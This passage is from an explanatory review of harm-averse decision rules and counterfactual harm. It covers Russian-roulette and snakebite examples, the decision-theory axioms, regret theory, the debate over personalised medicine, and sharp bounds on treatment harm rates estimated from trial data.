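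Outcome data alone are enough to measure harm under the interventionist definition that Sawant and Stensrud favour, which counts only a loss of expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility never does this kind of harm when the standard of care is one of its options. But the definition treats A and B alike, even though treatment 1 in B kills 20 of every 100 patients who take it, all of whom would otherwise have recovered, and in A it kills no such patients.

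## Is it rational to weigh a harm above an equal benefit?

Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun that holds one bullet, and somebody offers you a seven-chamber gun with one bullet instead. You should switch, because that lowers your risk of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) show in *Russian roulette* that an agent that gives extra weight to harm may tell you to keep the six-chamber gun.

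Take the six-chamber gun as the default action, and assume that the two guns' results are independent. For every 42 players, we can then expect the following:

| | Would live with six chambers | Would die with six chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with seven chambers | 30 | 6 |
| Would die with seven chambers | 5 | 1 |

For every 42 players, switching saves six and kills five, so the gain in expected utility is 1/42 and the expected harm is 5/42. The agent switches only if the gain exceeds λ times the harm, so λ must be below 0.2. Gelman and Mikhaeil count killing someone as twice as bad as saving someone is good. That corresponds to λ = 1, so their agent keeps the six-chamber gun.

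We can work out how much safer the new gun would have to be. If the risk of death is p with the old gun and q with the new one, switching has an expected benefit of p(1 − q) and an expected harm of q(1 − p). The agent therefore switches only if

p/(1 − p) > (1 + λ) × q/(1 − q)

For the agent to prefer the new gun, it must cut the odds of death by more than a factor of 1 + λ. At λ = 1, the odds must fall from 1:5 to below 1:10, so the agent turns down every gun with fewer than eleven chambers and is indifferent at eleven.

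### Worse odds for everyone

The seven-chamber gun stochastically dominates the six-chamber gun, because it gives a higher chance of survival and there are only two outcomes. The agent's choice therefore violates stochastic dominance. It doesn't violate statewise dominance, because in 5 cases out of 42 the player would die with the seven-chamber gun but survive with the six-chamber gun.

The verdict depends on whether the two guns would kill the same people. Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 decides both games. The six-chamber gun kills you if the number is below 1/6, and the seven-chamber gun kills you if it is below 1/7. Then anyone the seven-chamber gun kills would also have been killed by the six-chamber gun.

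| Players killed by both guns | Killed by switching, per 42 | Saved by switching, per 42 | Agent switches if |
|---|---|---|---|
| As few as possible | 6 | 7 | λ is below 0.17 |
| As many as chance would produce | 5 | 6 | λ is below 0.2 |
| As many as possible | 0 | 1 | λ has any value of zero or more |

The agent's advice depends entirely on which row is true. But a player who cares only about surviving has no reason to ask, because the risks of death are 1/6 and 1/7 in every row.

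This is a serious objection to harm aversion. Every player is more likely to survive with the new gun and would presumably choose it. If an agent refuses it on their behalf, each player is less likely to survive, and more of them die.

The objection applies only to an agent that gives up expected utility to avoid harm. An agent that used harm only to break ties would always take the better gun.

### Facts about the person and facts about the gun

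Gelman and Mikhaeil think the problem comes from treating each player as having a fixed outcome under each gun. They compare the guns with a medical case that has the same numbers. An antidote to a deadly snakebite fails only for the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails only for the seventh with an unrelated genetic condition. Nobody knows who has which condition, and all patients must get the same antidote.

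Switching antidotes also saves six patients in 42 and kills five. But the five are now particular people whom the old antidote would have cured and whose genes make the new one useless to them. Hesitating seems less absurd here than in the case of the guns.

For the guns, Gelman and Mikhaeil propose stochastic potential outcomes, where a person's outcome under an action is a probability instead of a definite result. Each player has a 5/6 chance of survival with the old gun and a 6/7 chance with the new one. We compare these chances for each person, then average over people. Switching raises everyone's chance by 1/42, so it does no harm, and the agent switches at any λ of zero or more. In the snakebite case, the patients' outcomes stay definite, so the harm is still 5/42.

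It can be hard to tell which kind of case we are in. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company will lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 unless it acts, in which case it will lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, but by a fact nobody cares about. They suggest treating the outcome as chance. The choice of model then depends partly on why we care about harm.

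Koch and colleagues object that the remedy is ambiguous. Let Y(0) and Y(1) be 1 for survival and 0 for death under the default and the action, respectively. We can then write harm as max{0, Y(0) − Y(1)} or as Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)). The two formulas agree when outcomes are definite. But if we replace the outcomes with survival chances of 5/6 under the default and 6/7 under the action, the first gives zero and the second gives 5/42, which brings back the original problem. The first formula seems closer to what Gelman and Mikhaeil intend. But when everyone has the same chances, an agent using it chooses the option with the better survival rate whatever the value of λ.

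In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) reaches the second formula by a different argument. Judea Pearl's standard approach to counterfactuals makes every outcome definite by adding hidden factors to the model. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that these factors may not exist. Beckers agrees with Dawid that some outcomes are a matter of chance, but argues that counterfactuals still make sense. On his account, once a model includes all the causes of an outcome, the potential outcomes are independent of one another. Switching guns then has a harm of 5/42 even though nothing about the players determines who dies.

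On this view, almost any treatment harms someone. Even swapping the six-chamber gun for an identical one would have an expected harm of 5/36, because some players who would have survived with the first gun would die with the second. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, conclude that a λ chosen with definite outcomes in mind is stricter than intended when outcomes depend on chance. They suggest choosing λ by looking at how much harm a completely ineffective treatment would do.

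### Do harm-averse preferences break the axioms?

Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that a utility that depends on what would have happened violates the axioms of classical decision theory. If so, someone might be able to exploit an agent with such a utility through a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off.

The axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they concern preferences between lotteries:

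- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, it likes p at least as much as r.
- **Independence:** if it prefers p to q, it also prefers a 30% chance of p and a 70% chance of r to a 30% chance of q and a 70% chance of r. The same holds for other probabilities.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.

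Koch and colleagues keep all four axioms but change what counts as a prize. Normally a prize is an actual outcome, such as surviving, but in their framework it is a full description of the action, the context and every potential outcome. So surviving when the other gun would have killed you is a different prize from surviving when you would have lived either way.

They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function over these longer descriptions whose expected value the agent maximises. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Harm-penalised utility with a fixed default is one such function, so it satisfies all four axioms on this larger set of prizes. It does violate the extra axiom mentioned earlier, indifference to what would have happened otherwise.

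The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theorem to a longer list of prizes. It shows that the preference is consistent, but this is a weak defence of the preference itself. If prizes are described in enough detail, even a preference for dying on a Tuesday over living on a Wednesday can satisfy all four axioms. The agent that keeps the six-chamber gun is also consistent, but its choice leads to more deaths.

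The axioms also require comparisons that nobody could face as real choices. The agent has to rank policies across populations with different joint distributions of potential outcomes, including policies that depend on knowing what would happen to each patient under every treatment. Koch and colleagues show that without comparisons across populations, an observer of the agent's choices can't separate its probabilities from its utilities.

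### The judge and the cash bail

Koch and colleagues argue that the advice to keep the six-chamber gun is reasonable in other settings. For example, a judge can release an arrested person without conditions or impose cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. About 83% of people would avoid rearrest if released, compared with 86% with bail, which are the same as the survival rates of the two guns. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who especially dislikes harm done by the state might prefer release, even though it leads to more rearrests.

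Many people would agree with this judge, but their reason may be the burden of bail rather than harm aversion. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail, including people who would never have been rearrested. An ordinary utility function can count that burden against imposing bail. If avoiding a rearrest is worth 1, a burden above 1/42, or about 0.024, makes release the better choice with no penalty for harm. The case would support harm aversion only if release still seemed better after we counted the burden.

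### Fixed defaults, shifting defaults and regret

As we saw earlier, a fixed default keeps the agent's preferences from running in a circle. Regret theory, an account of choice from economics, doesn't have this protection. In regret theory, how much you enjoy a prize depends on what the option you rejected would have paid. Koch and colleagues use a version by the decision theorist David Bell, in which receiving y when the other option would have paid y′ is worth

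y + 1 − exp(−k(y − y′))

for some positive number k. Missing out on $2 is more than twice as bad as missing out on $1.

Now suppose there are three tickets for a draw with three equally likely results:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| Ticket B | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Ticket C | $3 | $1 | $2 |

Ticket A pays $1 less than ticket B in two cases and $2 more in the third. Missing $2 once bothers the agent more than missing $1 twice, so it prefers A to B. For the same reason, it prefers B to C and C to A. The agent is therefore open to a money pump, because it would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the ticket it started with.

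If utility is money, a harm-averse agent won't trade tickets A, B and C in a cycle. Each ticket pays $2 on average. If A is always the default, the agent ranks A first and B and C equal second, because B and C each have an expected harm of two-thirds of a dollar. If the default is whichever ticket the agent currently holds, it keeps that ticket, because no exchange raises the average payment.

Koch and colleagues give a condition for avoiding circular preferences when an agent compares options in pairs and treats the two options alike. Its preferences are transitive for all lotteries, whatever the joint distribution of their outcomes, only if its utility is a term for the actual outcome plus a term that is the same whichever option the agent picks. The second term can't affect the choice, so regret then makes no difference.

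The agent can also avoid circular preferences by scoring all the options together in one fixed comparison. Its preference between two options may then depend on a third that it can't choose. Harm aversion has this feature too, since the default affects the ranking of two treatments even if the default is no longer available.

### The Allais paradox

People often make choices that expected utility can't explain. Koch and colleagues show that counterfactual utilities can explain a well-known case. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with each chance of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the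 second implies that it is less.

Bell's formula predicts both choices if the lotteries are independent and k is at least 0.003. In the first pair, anyone who gambles and loses has given up a certain $3,000. In the second, someone who picks the 25% chance of $3,000 may win nothing and find that the other lottery would have paid $4,000, an outcome to which the formula assigns a very large regret.

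Harm-penalised utility can also produce the pattern, if the chance of $4,000 is the default in both experiments. When λ is 1, the agent leaves the default only if the expected benefit is more than twice the expected harm. Suppose the utilities of $0, $3,000 and $4,000 are 0, 0.9 and 1. In the first experiment, taking the certain $3,000 has an expected benefit of 0.18 and an expected harm of 0.08, so the agent takes it. In the second, switching to the chance of $3,000 has the same expected benefit but an expected harm of 0.155, so the agent refuses. If the $3,000 option is the default in both experiments, however, no positive λ produces the pattern, whatever the utilities.

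The experiments are evidence that people may care about what they could have had, but much weaker evidence that they should, especially when a doctor or a machine is choosing for someone else.

### The dispute over personalised medicine

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that patients have good reason to care about harm as well as survival rates. Suppose that in a trial, 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. If it also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to want it in the first case, but only people in severe pain to want it in the second. A patient who doesn't know how she would respond has a 90% chance of survival in both cases, so λ represents this difference in attitude.

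In the main example, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% in a trial, for both men and women. Researchers then survey patients who choose for themselves whether to take it. Among men, 70% take the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't.

The men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. This equals the entire survival rate without treatment in the trial, so the men who choose the drug would all have died without it. The men who take the drug and survive make up 49% of all men, which equals the entire survival rate with treatment, so the men who avoid the drug would all have died if they had taken it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. It saves 28% of women and kills none, based on a survey with different survival rates.

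Mueller and Pearl call the danger to men a serious cause for concern, but they don't give a formula for deciding whether to treat them. Watson and Beckers interpret their proposal as a rule to treat if

P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm)

This is the harm-averse agent's rule, where the default is no treatment. For men, the drug satisfies the rule if λ is below 0.28/0.21, or about 1.33.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject the whole approach as "dangerously misguided". They try a rule that requires three units of benefit per unit of harm (λ = 2). The rule withholds the drug from men, so 21% of them recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn would treat whenever treatment raises the chance of recovery. No other rule that uses the same information about patients can produce more recoveries, so more patients die wherever harm aversion changes the decision.

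In this example, asking the men what they want works better than either rule. If doctors give the drug only to men who would choose it, 70% survive and the drug kills nobody. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) points out that doctors can record which treatment a patient prefers. The drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who want it and lowers it by 70 points among those who don't. An ordinary comparison of averages within each group therefore also shows the harm, and shows which group it occurs in.

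Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this isn't a coincidence. When researchers can properly combine a trial with a survey, they can prove from the data that some patients suffer counterfactual harm if and only if they can prove that treatment lowers average survival among those who want it or among those who don't. The two kinds of analysis therefore always give the same answer about whether the data show any harm. They can still lead to different decisions when treatment may harm people whom nobody can identify in advance, and λ matters in those cases.

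Dawid and Senn also complain that the data rarely determine the probability of harm. Another of their examples has the same trial results but a different survey, and there the probability could be anywhere from zero to 12%. Watson and Beckers reply that a decision may not need the exact figure. Even at 12%, the gain of 28 points is 2.33 times the harm, so an agent with λ = 2 should treat.

### Who wants the extra weight?

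In an earlier paper, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) question why harm should get extra weight at all. A doctor can save a life by withholding a drug from a patient it would kill, or by giving it to a patient it would save. Someone who values the first more must think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

They doubt that medical ethics supports this weighting when outcomes are uncertain. Doctors must not impose undue risks, and they are usually judged by whether they followed a standard of due care. A doctor normally meets that standard by prescribing a new treatment that did as well as the old one in trials, even if the new treatment kills some patients who would have lived on the old one.

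A man who knows only that his chance of survival is 49% with a drug and 21% without it would probably want the drug. If his doctor withholds it because she would feel worse about killing a patient than about failing to save one, she puts her wish not to cause a death above his wish to live. Her feeling seems reasonable, but acting on it is hard to defend unless the patient shares her attitude.

People who defend weighing a harm above an equal benefit often appeal to the maxim "first, do no harm". Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, argues that the maxim doesn't help them. It isn't in the Hippocratic Oath or the other Hippocratic writings, and he cites Cedric Smith, a historian of the phrase, who traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. It also has no larger ethical framework behind it to explain how to apply it.

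A similar line in the Hippocratic *Epidemics* tells physicians to make a habit of helping, or at least of doing no harm. Mikhaeil reads this as part of a professional ethic about a physician's character and her duty to each patient, not as a formula for comparing deaths in a population. He adds that modern medicine gives patients a say in how to weigh benefits and risks, so statisticians should focus on estimating those risks and reducing inequalities in care.

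Koch and colleagues similarly conclude that statisticians shouldn't prescribe anyone's utility function. If the patient chooses the weight λ, someone has to ask her what it is, and a single value built into a system for all patients would be wrong for many of them. This doesn't show that a patient who cares about harm is irrational, but it means a system's designers can't justify a particular λ by citing the maxim.

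### The paralysis argument

Giving extra weight to harm causes a further problem once we count all the consequences of an action. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen raise this problem for moral theories that treat reasons against doing harm as stronger than reasons to help.

When you drive across town, you slightly change the timing of other people's journeys. Those changes spread, and eventually different people are in the wrong place when an accident happens. Your trip will probably lead to the deaths of some people who would otherwise have lived longer, and prevent the early deaths of about as many others. If harms weigh more than equal benefits, these effects together count against the trip. The same is true of almost everything else you could do, so weighing harms more heavily implies that you should do as little as possible.

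The argument also applies to harm-penalised utility when the default is staying at home. Suppose you could drive to a hospital and save one life for certain, but the knock-on effects of the drive would kill 100 people and save 100 others. The expected benefit is 101 lives and the expected harm is 100, so an agent with λ above 0.01 would stay at home.

One reply is that staying at home also changes who lives and who dies. The formula counts it as harmless only because it is the default. If the default is instead driving to work, because that is what you usually do, staying at home becomes the harmful option. Changing the default in this way replaces the bias towards inaction with a bias towards whatever the default is, like the agent that keeps whichever gun it has.

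We could instead use path-specific harm and ignore effects that pass through long chains of accidents and other people's choices. This fits the ordinary view that careful drivers aren't to blame for a crash that their trip indirectly led to years later. But it again raises the worry about who chooses which paths count, since a company that pollutes a river would want its effects excluded as too indirect.

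Another reply uses stochastic potential outcomes. Before you set off, nobody has any reason to expect to fare worse if you drive than if you stay at home. If harming someone means lowering their chances, the knock-on effects of your trip do almost no harm, and you can drive to the hospital. This is the most attractive reply, because it also gives the right answer about the guns. But it depends on treating the victims of future accidents like the roulette players rather than the snakebite patients, although in a deterministic world who the victims are would be as fixed as anyone's genes.

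MacAskill and Mogensen favour accepting, in practice, a demanding duty to do good with a focus on the long term. An action is then worth its side effects if it improves the future enough. For an agent with λ = 1, an action whose side effects kill 100 people would have to save more than 200.

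## How far can data settle expected harm?

Once a doctor has decided how much weight to give harm, she still has to find out how much harm a treatment does. The best evidence she could hope for is a perfect randomised trial, with thousands of patients, no dropouts and everyone taking the treatment they were assigned. Even this trial wouldn't settle the amount of harm because, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, it doesn't show how each person's outcome with treatment compares with the same person's outcome without it. Recruiting more patients would make the survival rates more precise but wouldn't provide this comparison.

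### The range that a trial allows

Suppose there are only two outcomes, survival (utility 1) and death (utility 0). Let p₀ be the survival rate under the default action, p₁ the rate under the action the doctor is considering, and h the share of patients who would live under the default but die under the action. This share is also the expected harm. The three numbers determine how many patients there are of each type:

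| Type of patient | Share |
|---|---|
| Lives either way | p₀ − h |
| Lives only under the default (harmed) | h |
| Lives only under the action (benefits) | p₁ − p₀ + h |
| Dies either way | 1 − p₁ − h |

None of these shares can be negative, so

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

The harm is at least as large as any fall in survival, and no larger than either the share of patients who would live under the default or the share who would die under the action. Every h in this range gives four valid shares, so trial data on survival alone can't narrow it. Statisticians call such bounds sharp, and they call a quantity identified when the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value.

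Each of the two treatments from earlier raises survival from 50% to 80%, so the harm of each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. In Richens and colleagues' model, it is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Environments A and B put treatment 1 at opposite ends of the range. An agent can't tell from these survival rates which treatment is less harmful, but if its λ is below 1.5, it would still give either one rather than nothing, because the gain of 0.3 is 1.5 times the greatest possible harm.

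The width of the range equals the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁, so the range is widest when the rate is 50% in both arms. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half of users click when shown the old version and half click when shown the new one. The new version may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have led half of the users to click who otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking.

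The range is narrow when death is rare, but it can still be too wide to settle whether a doctor should treat. If a drug raises survival from 99.8% to 99.9%, at most one patient in 1,000 dies who would have lived without it. The gain in survival is also one in 1,000, so a doctor with λ above 1 still can't be sure that the drug is worth giving.

### Dividing patients into groups

Kallus calls h the fraction negatively affected and derives sharp bounds that use whatever researchers recorded about people beforehand. If X stands for those characteristics, the bounds are

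E[max{0, p₀(X) − p₁(X)}] ≤ h ≤ E[min{p₀(X), 1 − p₁(X)}]

This means working out the range separately for each group of similar people and then averaging. For example, suppose a blood test divides the patients into two groups of equal size:

| | Survival untreated | Survival on the drug | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% | 85% | 10% | 15% |
| Group 2 | 5% | 75% | 0% | 5% |
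| Everyone | 50% | 80% | 5% | 10% |

Without the blood test, the share of all patients harmed by the drug could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The test shows that the drug lowers survival in group 1, so it must harm some patients. But an agent that maximised expected utility and knew the test results would withhold the drug from group 1, which would raise overall survival from 80% to 85%. Any remaining harm would be in group 2, and it could be zero.

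Kallus proves that this always happens when there are two possible outcomes. If each group gets the treatment with the better average result, the data are always consistent with the policy harming nobody. An agent with λ = 0 would therefore already avoid any harm that can be proved from the data, if it could treat the groups differently.

Characteristics also have to predict survival to be useful. In an example from *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), a treatment helps 20% of one group and harms none of them, but it helps 50% of another group and harms 30%. In both groups, 40% survive without treatment and 60% survive with it. A trial would find no difference between the groups, and the range for the share harmed would be 0 to 40% in each.

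Kallus applied the method to data from a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who find work, and the results alone are consistent with nobody losing out. Using the participants' characteristics raises the lower bound on the share who would lose out above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work with the private provider but not with the public one.

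### The harm rate in an HIV trial

To use these bounds, researchers need to estimate each person's chances with and without treatment, and a poor statistical model can give misleading answers. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, propose a method that depends less on the model. (The treatment harm rate is another name for h.)

They prove that four groups are enough to reach the sharp bounds. Each patient has a probability of a good result and of a bad result with the treatment, and the same two without it. Her group depends on which of these four probabilities is largest. A machine-learning model predicts each patient's group, and the researchers then count the good results in each arm of each group, using patients whose data did not train the model. If the predictions are poor, the range is wider than necessary but still contains the true harm rate,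 apart from sampling error.

In one set of 1,000 simulated trials with 500 patients each, the true harm rate was 0.1%. Taking the probabilities from one type of model at face value gave an average range of 2.5% to 11.7% for the harm rate, and the range never contained the true rate. Using the same model only to sort patients into groups gave an average range of 0.1% to 15.2%, and the range contained the true rate in 77% of trials.

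Liang and Wu then applied the method to ACTG 175, a randomised trial in patients with HIV. They compared a combination of zidovudine and zalcitabine with zidovudine alone, and counted a result as good if the patient's CD4 cells, which the virus destroys, had increased after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the share of good results by 11.9 percentage points. These are the possible harm rates:

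| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results alone | 0% | 43.6% |
| Four groups, from a random forest model | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Other models gave upper limits between 31.7% and 35.8%. After allowing for sampling error, Liang and Wu found no evidence that the combination harms anyone.

The new range is more than a quarter narrower, but it is still too wide to settle a harm-averse agent's choice. Suppose a good result has utility 1, a bad one has utility 0 and zidovudine alone is the default. The agent gives the combination only if the gain in expected utility, 0.119, exceeds λ times the harm rate. The critical value of λ is therefore about 0.37 at the top of the range and about 30 at the bottom. With λ = 1, the agent should give the combination if it harms fewer than 11.9% of patients, but the trial data can't determine whether the harm rate is that low.

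### More than two outcomes

A trial with more than two possible outcomes can sometimes prove that a treatment harms some patients even if average utility stays the same. In the tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud, the average outcome is 3.5 on their six-point scale with either strong antibiotics or no treatment. But half of patients end up at level 2 with antibiotics, and only a sixth end up below level 4 without treatment. Therefore at least a third of patients, and at most half, do worse with antibiotics than without treatment.

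Everyone harmed in this example drops from level 4 to level 2. If each level is worth one unit of utility, the expected harm is between two-thirds and 1. An agent whose default is no treatment would therefore withhold the antibiotics at any positive λ. The trial data are enough to determine this choice, but not the exact amount of harm.

*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen, 2023) reports the general formula for the smallest possible harm rate when outcomes are ordered. For each outcome level, the formula takes the share of people who reach at least that level under the default and subtracts the share who do so under the action. The smallest possible harm rate is the largest of these differences. It is zero if the action stochastically dominates the default, meaning that people are at least as likely to reach each level under the action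 as under the default.

### What assumptions add

Researchers can narrow the range by assuming something about how a person's two outcomes are related. For a drug that raises survival from 50% to 80%, the most common assumptions have these effects:

| Assumption | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.2 |
| The outcomes are not negatively correlated | 0 to 0.1 |
| The outcomes are independent | 0.1 |
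| The drug never makes anyone worse off (monotonicity) | 0 |

In the original model, monotonicity holds for treatment 1 and independence holds for treatment 2, but survival rates can't show this. Monotonicity is also poorly suited to estimating how much harm a drug does, because it assumes that the drug harms no one.

*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) studies a similar assumption for outcomes on a continuous scale. Under this assumption, people keep their rank, so whoever would do best under one action would also do best under the other. Richens and colleagues implicitly assume this in the example of Alice's investment.

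If we knew only the distribution of returns under each action, the expected harm of multiplying her investment by 20 could be anywhere from $158 to $209. It would be highest if the larger investment did badly on the days the original did well. We can rule this out here because multiplying an investment multiplies whatever it would have earned. But we know that from how investments work, and doctors seldom know as much about how a drug works in each patient.

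Information about what happens between treatment and outcome can also help, if we add assumptions. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) studies computer models that simulate patients for clinical trials. In its main example, a patient receives treatment A or B and then moves into one of three equally likely health states. Follow-up care is the same after either treatment, and the chance of a bad outcome is 50% in every state.

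Final outcomes alone allow treatment A to harm up to half of patients compared with B. Qi and Xiong lower this limit to a third by making two assumptions:

- A patient in a given state would respond to follow-up care in the same way, whichever treatment brought her there.
- Her response to follow-up care is independent of the states to which the treatments would bring her.

Each patient now has one response for each of the three states. Each response is either good or bad, so at least two of the three must be the same. Even if A and B always lead to different states, a patient's outcomes under the two treatments can differ at most two-thirds of the time. Both treatments have the same average result, so half of those differences are harms.

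The harm could still be zero. Two simulators could therefore agree on every prediction about states and outcomes, with one implying that A harms nobody and the other that it harms a third of patients. Qi and Xiong also calculate what happens if the assumptions are only roughly true. If ρ and δ measure how far each may fail, the upper limit becomes

min{1/2, 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2}

When ρ and δ add up to a third, the limit is a half again, so the extra information doesn't help. In general, data can't reveal how large ρ and δ are.

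### Adding records of what patients choose

We can sometimes do better by combining a trial with records of patients who chose for themselves. In the earlier example from Mueller and Pearl, the combined data show that the drug harms exactly 21% of men, but neither source proves any harm on its own:

| Data | Possible harm to men |
|---|---|
| Records of men's own choices | 0 to 0.42 |
| Trial | 0 to 0.21 |
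| Both | 0.21 |

The first row follows from a theorem by Gabriel and colleagues, which allows for hidden factors that affect both what people choose and how well they do. With such factors, records alone can never rule out zero harm. The greatest possible harm is the share of men who avoid the drug and live plus the share who take it and die. Each share is 21%, so the maximum is 42%.

The combined data rarely give an exact figure. Sarvet and Stensrud explain when they do, using a result they credit to Dawid and Senn. A trial alone identifies the harm only if everybody or nobody survives in one of its arms. A trial combined with records identifies it only if this is true separately among people who would choose the treatment and among people who would avoid it. The example meets this condition because every man who chooses the drug would die without it, and every man who avoids it would die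 with it. Real patients are unlikely to avoid a fatal option so reliably.

Sarvet and Stensrud show that whenever the data identify a harm greater than zero in this way, each group contains either nobody whom the treatment would harm or nobody whom it would help. A doctor who asks patients what they would choose can then treat the group in which the treatment would harm nobody and leave the other group alone, whatever the value of λ. If the data instead identify the harm as zero, there is nothing to penalise. With two outcomes, then, these data identify the harm only when the weight on harm makes no difference to whom she should treat.

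### Which objectives can data settle?

Koch and Imai start from the objective and ask what data can determine about it. As we saw earlier, it has to be additive for data to determine how it ranks policies, unless we make extra assumptions. Koch and Imai work with losses, where lower is better. If d is the decision and y₀, y₁ and so on are a person's potential outcomes, an additive loss has the form

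ℓ(d; y) = c(y) + Σ wₖ(d, yₖ)

where the sum runs over the available options k. Each wₖ depends on the decision and a single potential outcome, so we can find its average from the results of people who received option k. The term c(y) may combine the potential outcomes in any way. We can't find its average, but it is the same for every decision, so it cancels when we compare policies.

An additive loss can depend on what would have happened otherwise, while an ordinary loss depends only on the decision and the actual outcome. Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two options, every additive loss ranks policies exactly as some ordinary loss does. In that case, additive losses add no form of harm aversion that data can settle.

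For example, suppose a doctor dislikes giving a drug to people who would have lived without it, and subtracts 0.2 for each of them who gets it. If Y(0) and Y(1) again stand for a patient's survival without and with the drug, the score is Y(1) − 0.2Y(0) for treating the patient and Y(0) for not treating. Adding 0.2Y(0) to both scores makes them Y(1) and 1.2Y(0), without changing the difference between them. The doctor therefore makes the same choices as one who ignores what would have happened otherwise and values survival at 1 with the drug and 1.2 without it.

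Once there are three or more options, an additive loss can depend on how many of the other options would also have worked, which Koch and Imai describe as the difficulty of the decision. They give figures for the judge who can release, supervise or detain a defendant. The loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention. Of the defendants, 40% would commit no crime if released, 45% if supervised and 100% if detained.

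Counting only these losses, the judge should detain everyone, because detention has an average loss of 0.3 and either alternative has about 0.6. If detention also carries a penalty r for each milder option that would also have prevented a crime, and needless supervision carries a tenth of r, the average loss from detention rises to 0.3 + 0.85r. Supervision becomes the best policy when r reaches about 0.35, and release when r reaches 0.5. No ordinary loss ranks the judge's policies in the same way for every population.

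But the judge can't add a penalty for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes at once, so the loss would no longer be additive.

### Why the harm penalty fails the condition

The harm term has the same problem, and Koch and Imai provide a test that we can apply without any data. For a choice between treating and not treating, harm-penalised utility assigns these gains to treatment:

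| Patient | Gain from treating |
|---|---|
| Lives either way | 0 |
| Dies either way | 0 |
| Lives only if treated | 1 |
| Lives only if untreated | −(1 + λ) |

The objective is additive only if the first two gains have the same sum as the last two. The first two sum to 0 and the last two to −λ, so harm-penalised utility meets this condition only if λ is zero.

A trial can't distinguish between two populations. In one, half of patients live either way and half die either way. In the other, treatment saves half of patients and kills half. In both, 50% survive with treatment and 50% without it. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to treatment in both populations. A harm-averse agent is indifferent in the first, but in the second it scores treatment λ/2 lower than no treatment, where λ is the weight it gives to harm. Koch and colleagues show that additive objectives require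 indifference to how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are paired, and harm aversion is a preference about that pairing.

We can also see the problem in the formula. As before, the harm of treating a patient is Y(0) − Y(0)Y(1), so her harm-penalised utility under treatment is

Y(1) − λY(0) + λY(0)Y(1)

The average over all patients is p₁ − λp₀ + λq, where q is the share who would live either way. A trial measures p₀ and p₁ but not q, which could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 for both original treatments.

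When λ is zero, q drops out and the doctor only has to compare survival rates. At any other λ, q is the only unknown in the score, and it affects only the harm penalty. The trial therefore doesn't determine this penalty, which is what distinguishes the objective from ordinary expected utility. To calculate it, the doctor needs a causal model that goes beyond the trial data. Otherwise, she needs a rule for choosing without knowing q.

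## How does a wrong model of the environment mislead the objective?

A doctor who uses a causal model to calculate harm can go wrong in three places. The model may be wrong about:

- the action, meaning how patients fare with the drug
- the default, meaning how they would fare without it
- the pairing, meaning which results with and without the drug belong to the same patient

Outcome data can reveal errors about the action or the default. If the model predicts that 80% of patients survive with the drug and only 70% do, the doctor will notice after treating enough of them. An error about the pairing changes no prediction she can check, because she never sees the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. Data can rule out a pairing only if the harm it implies is outside the range the survival rates allow.

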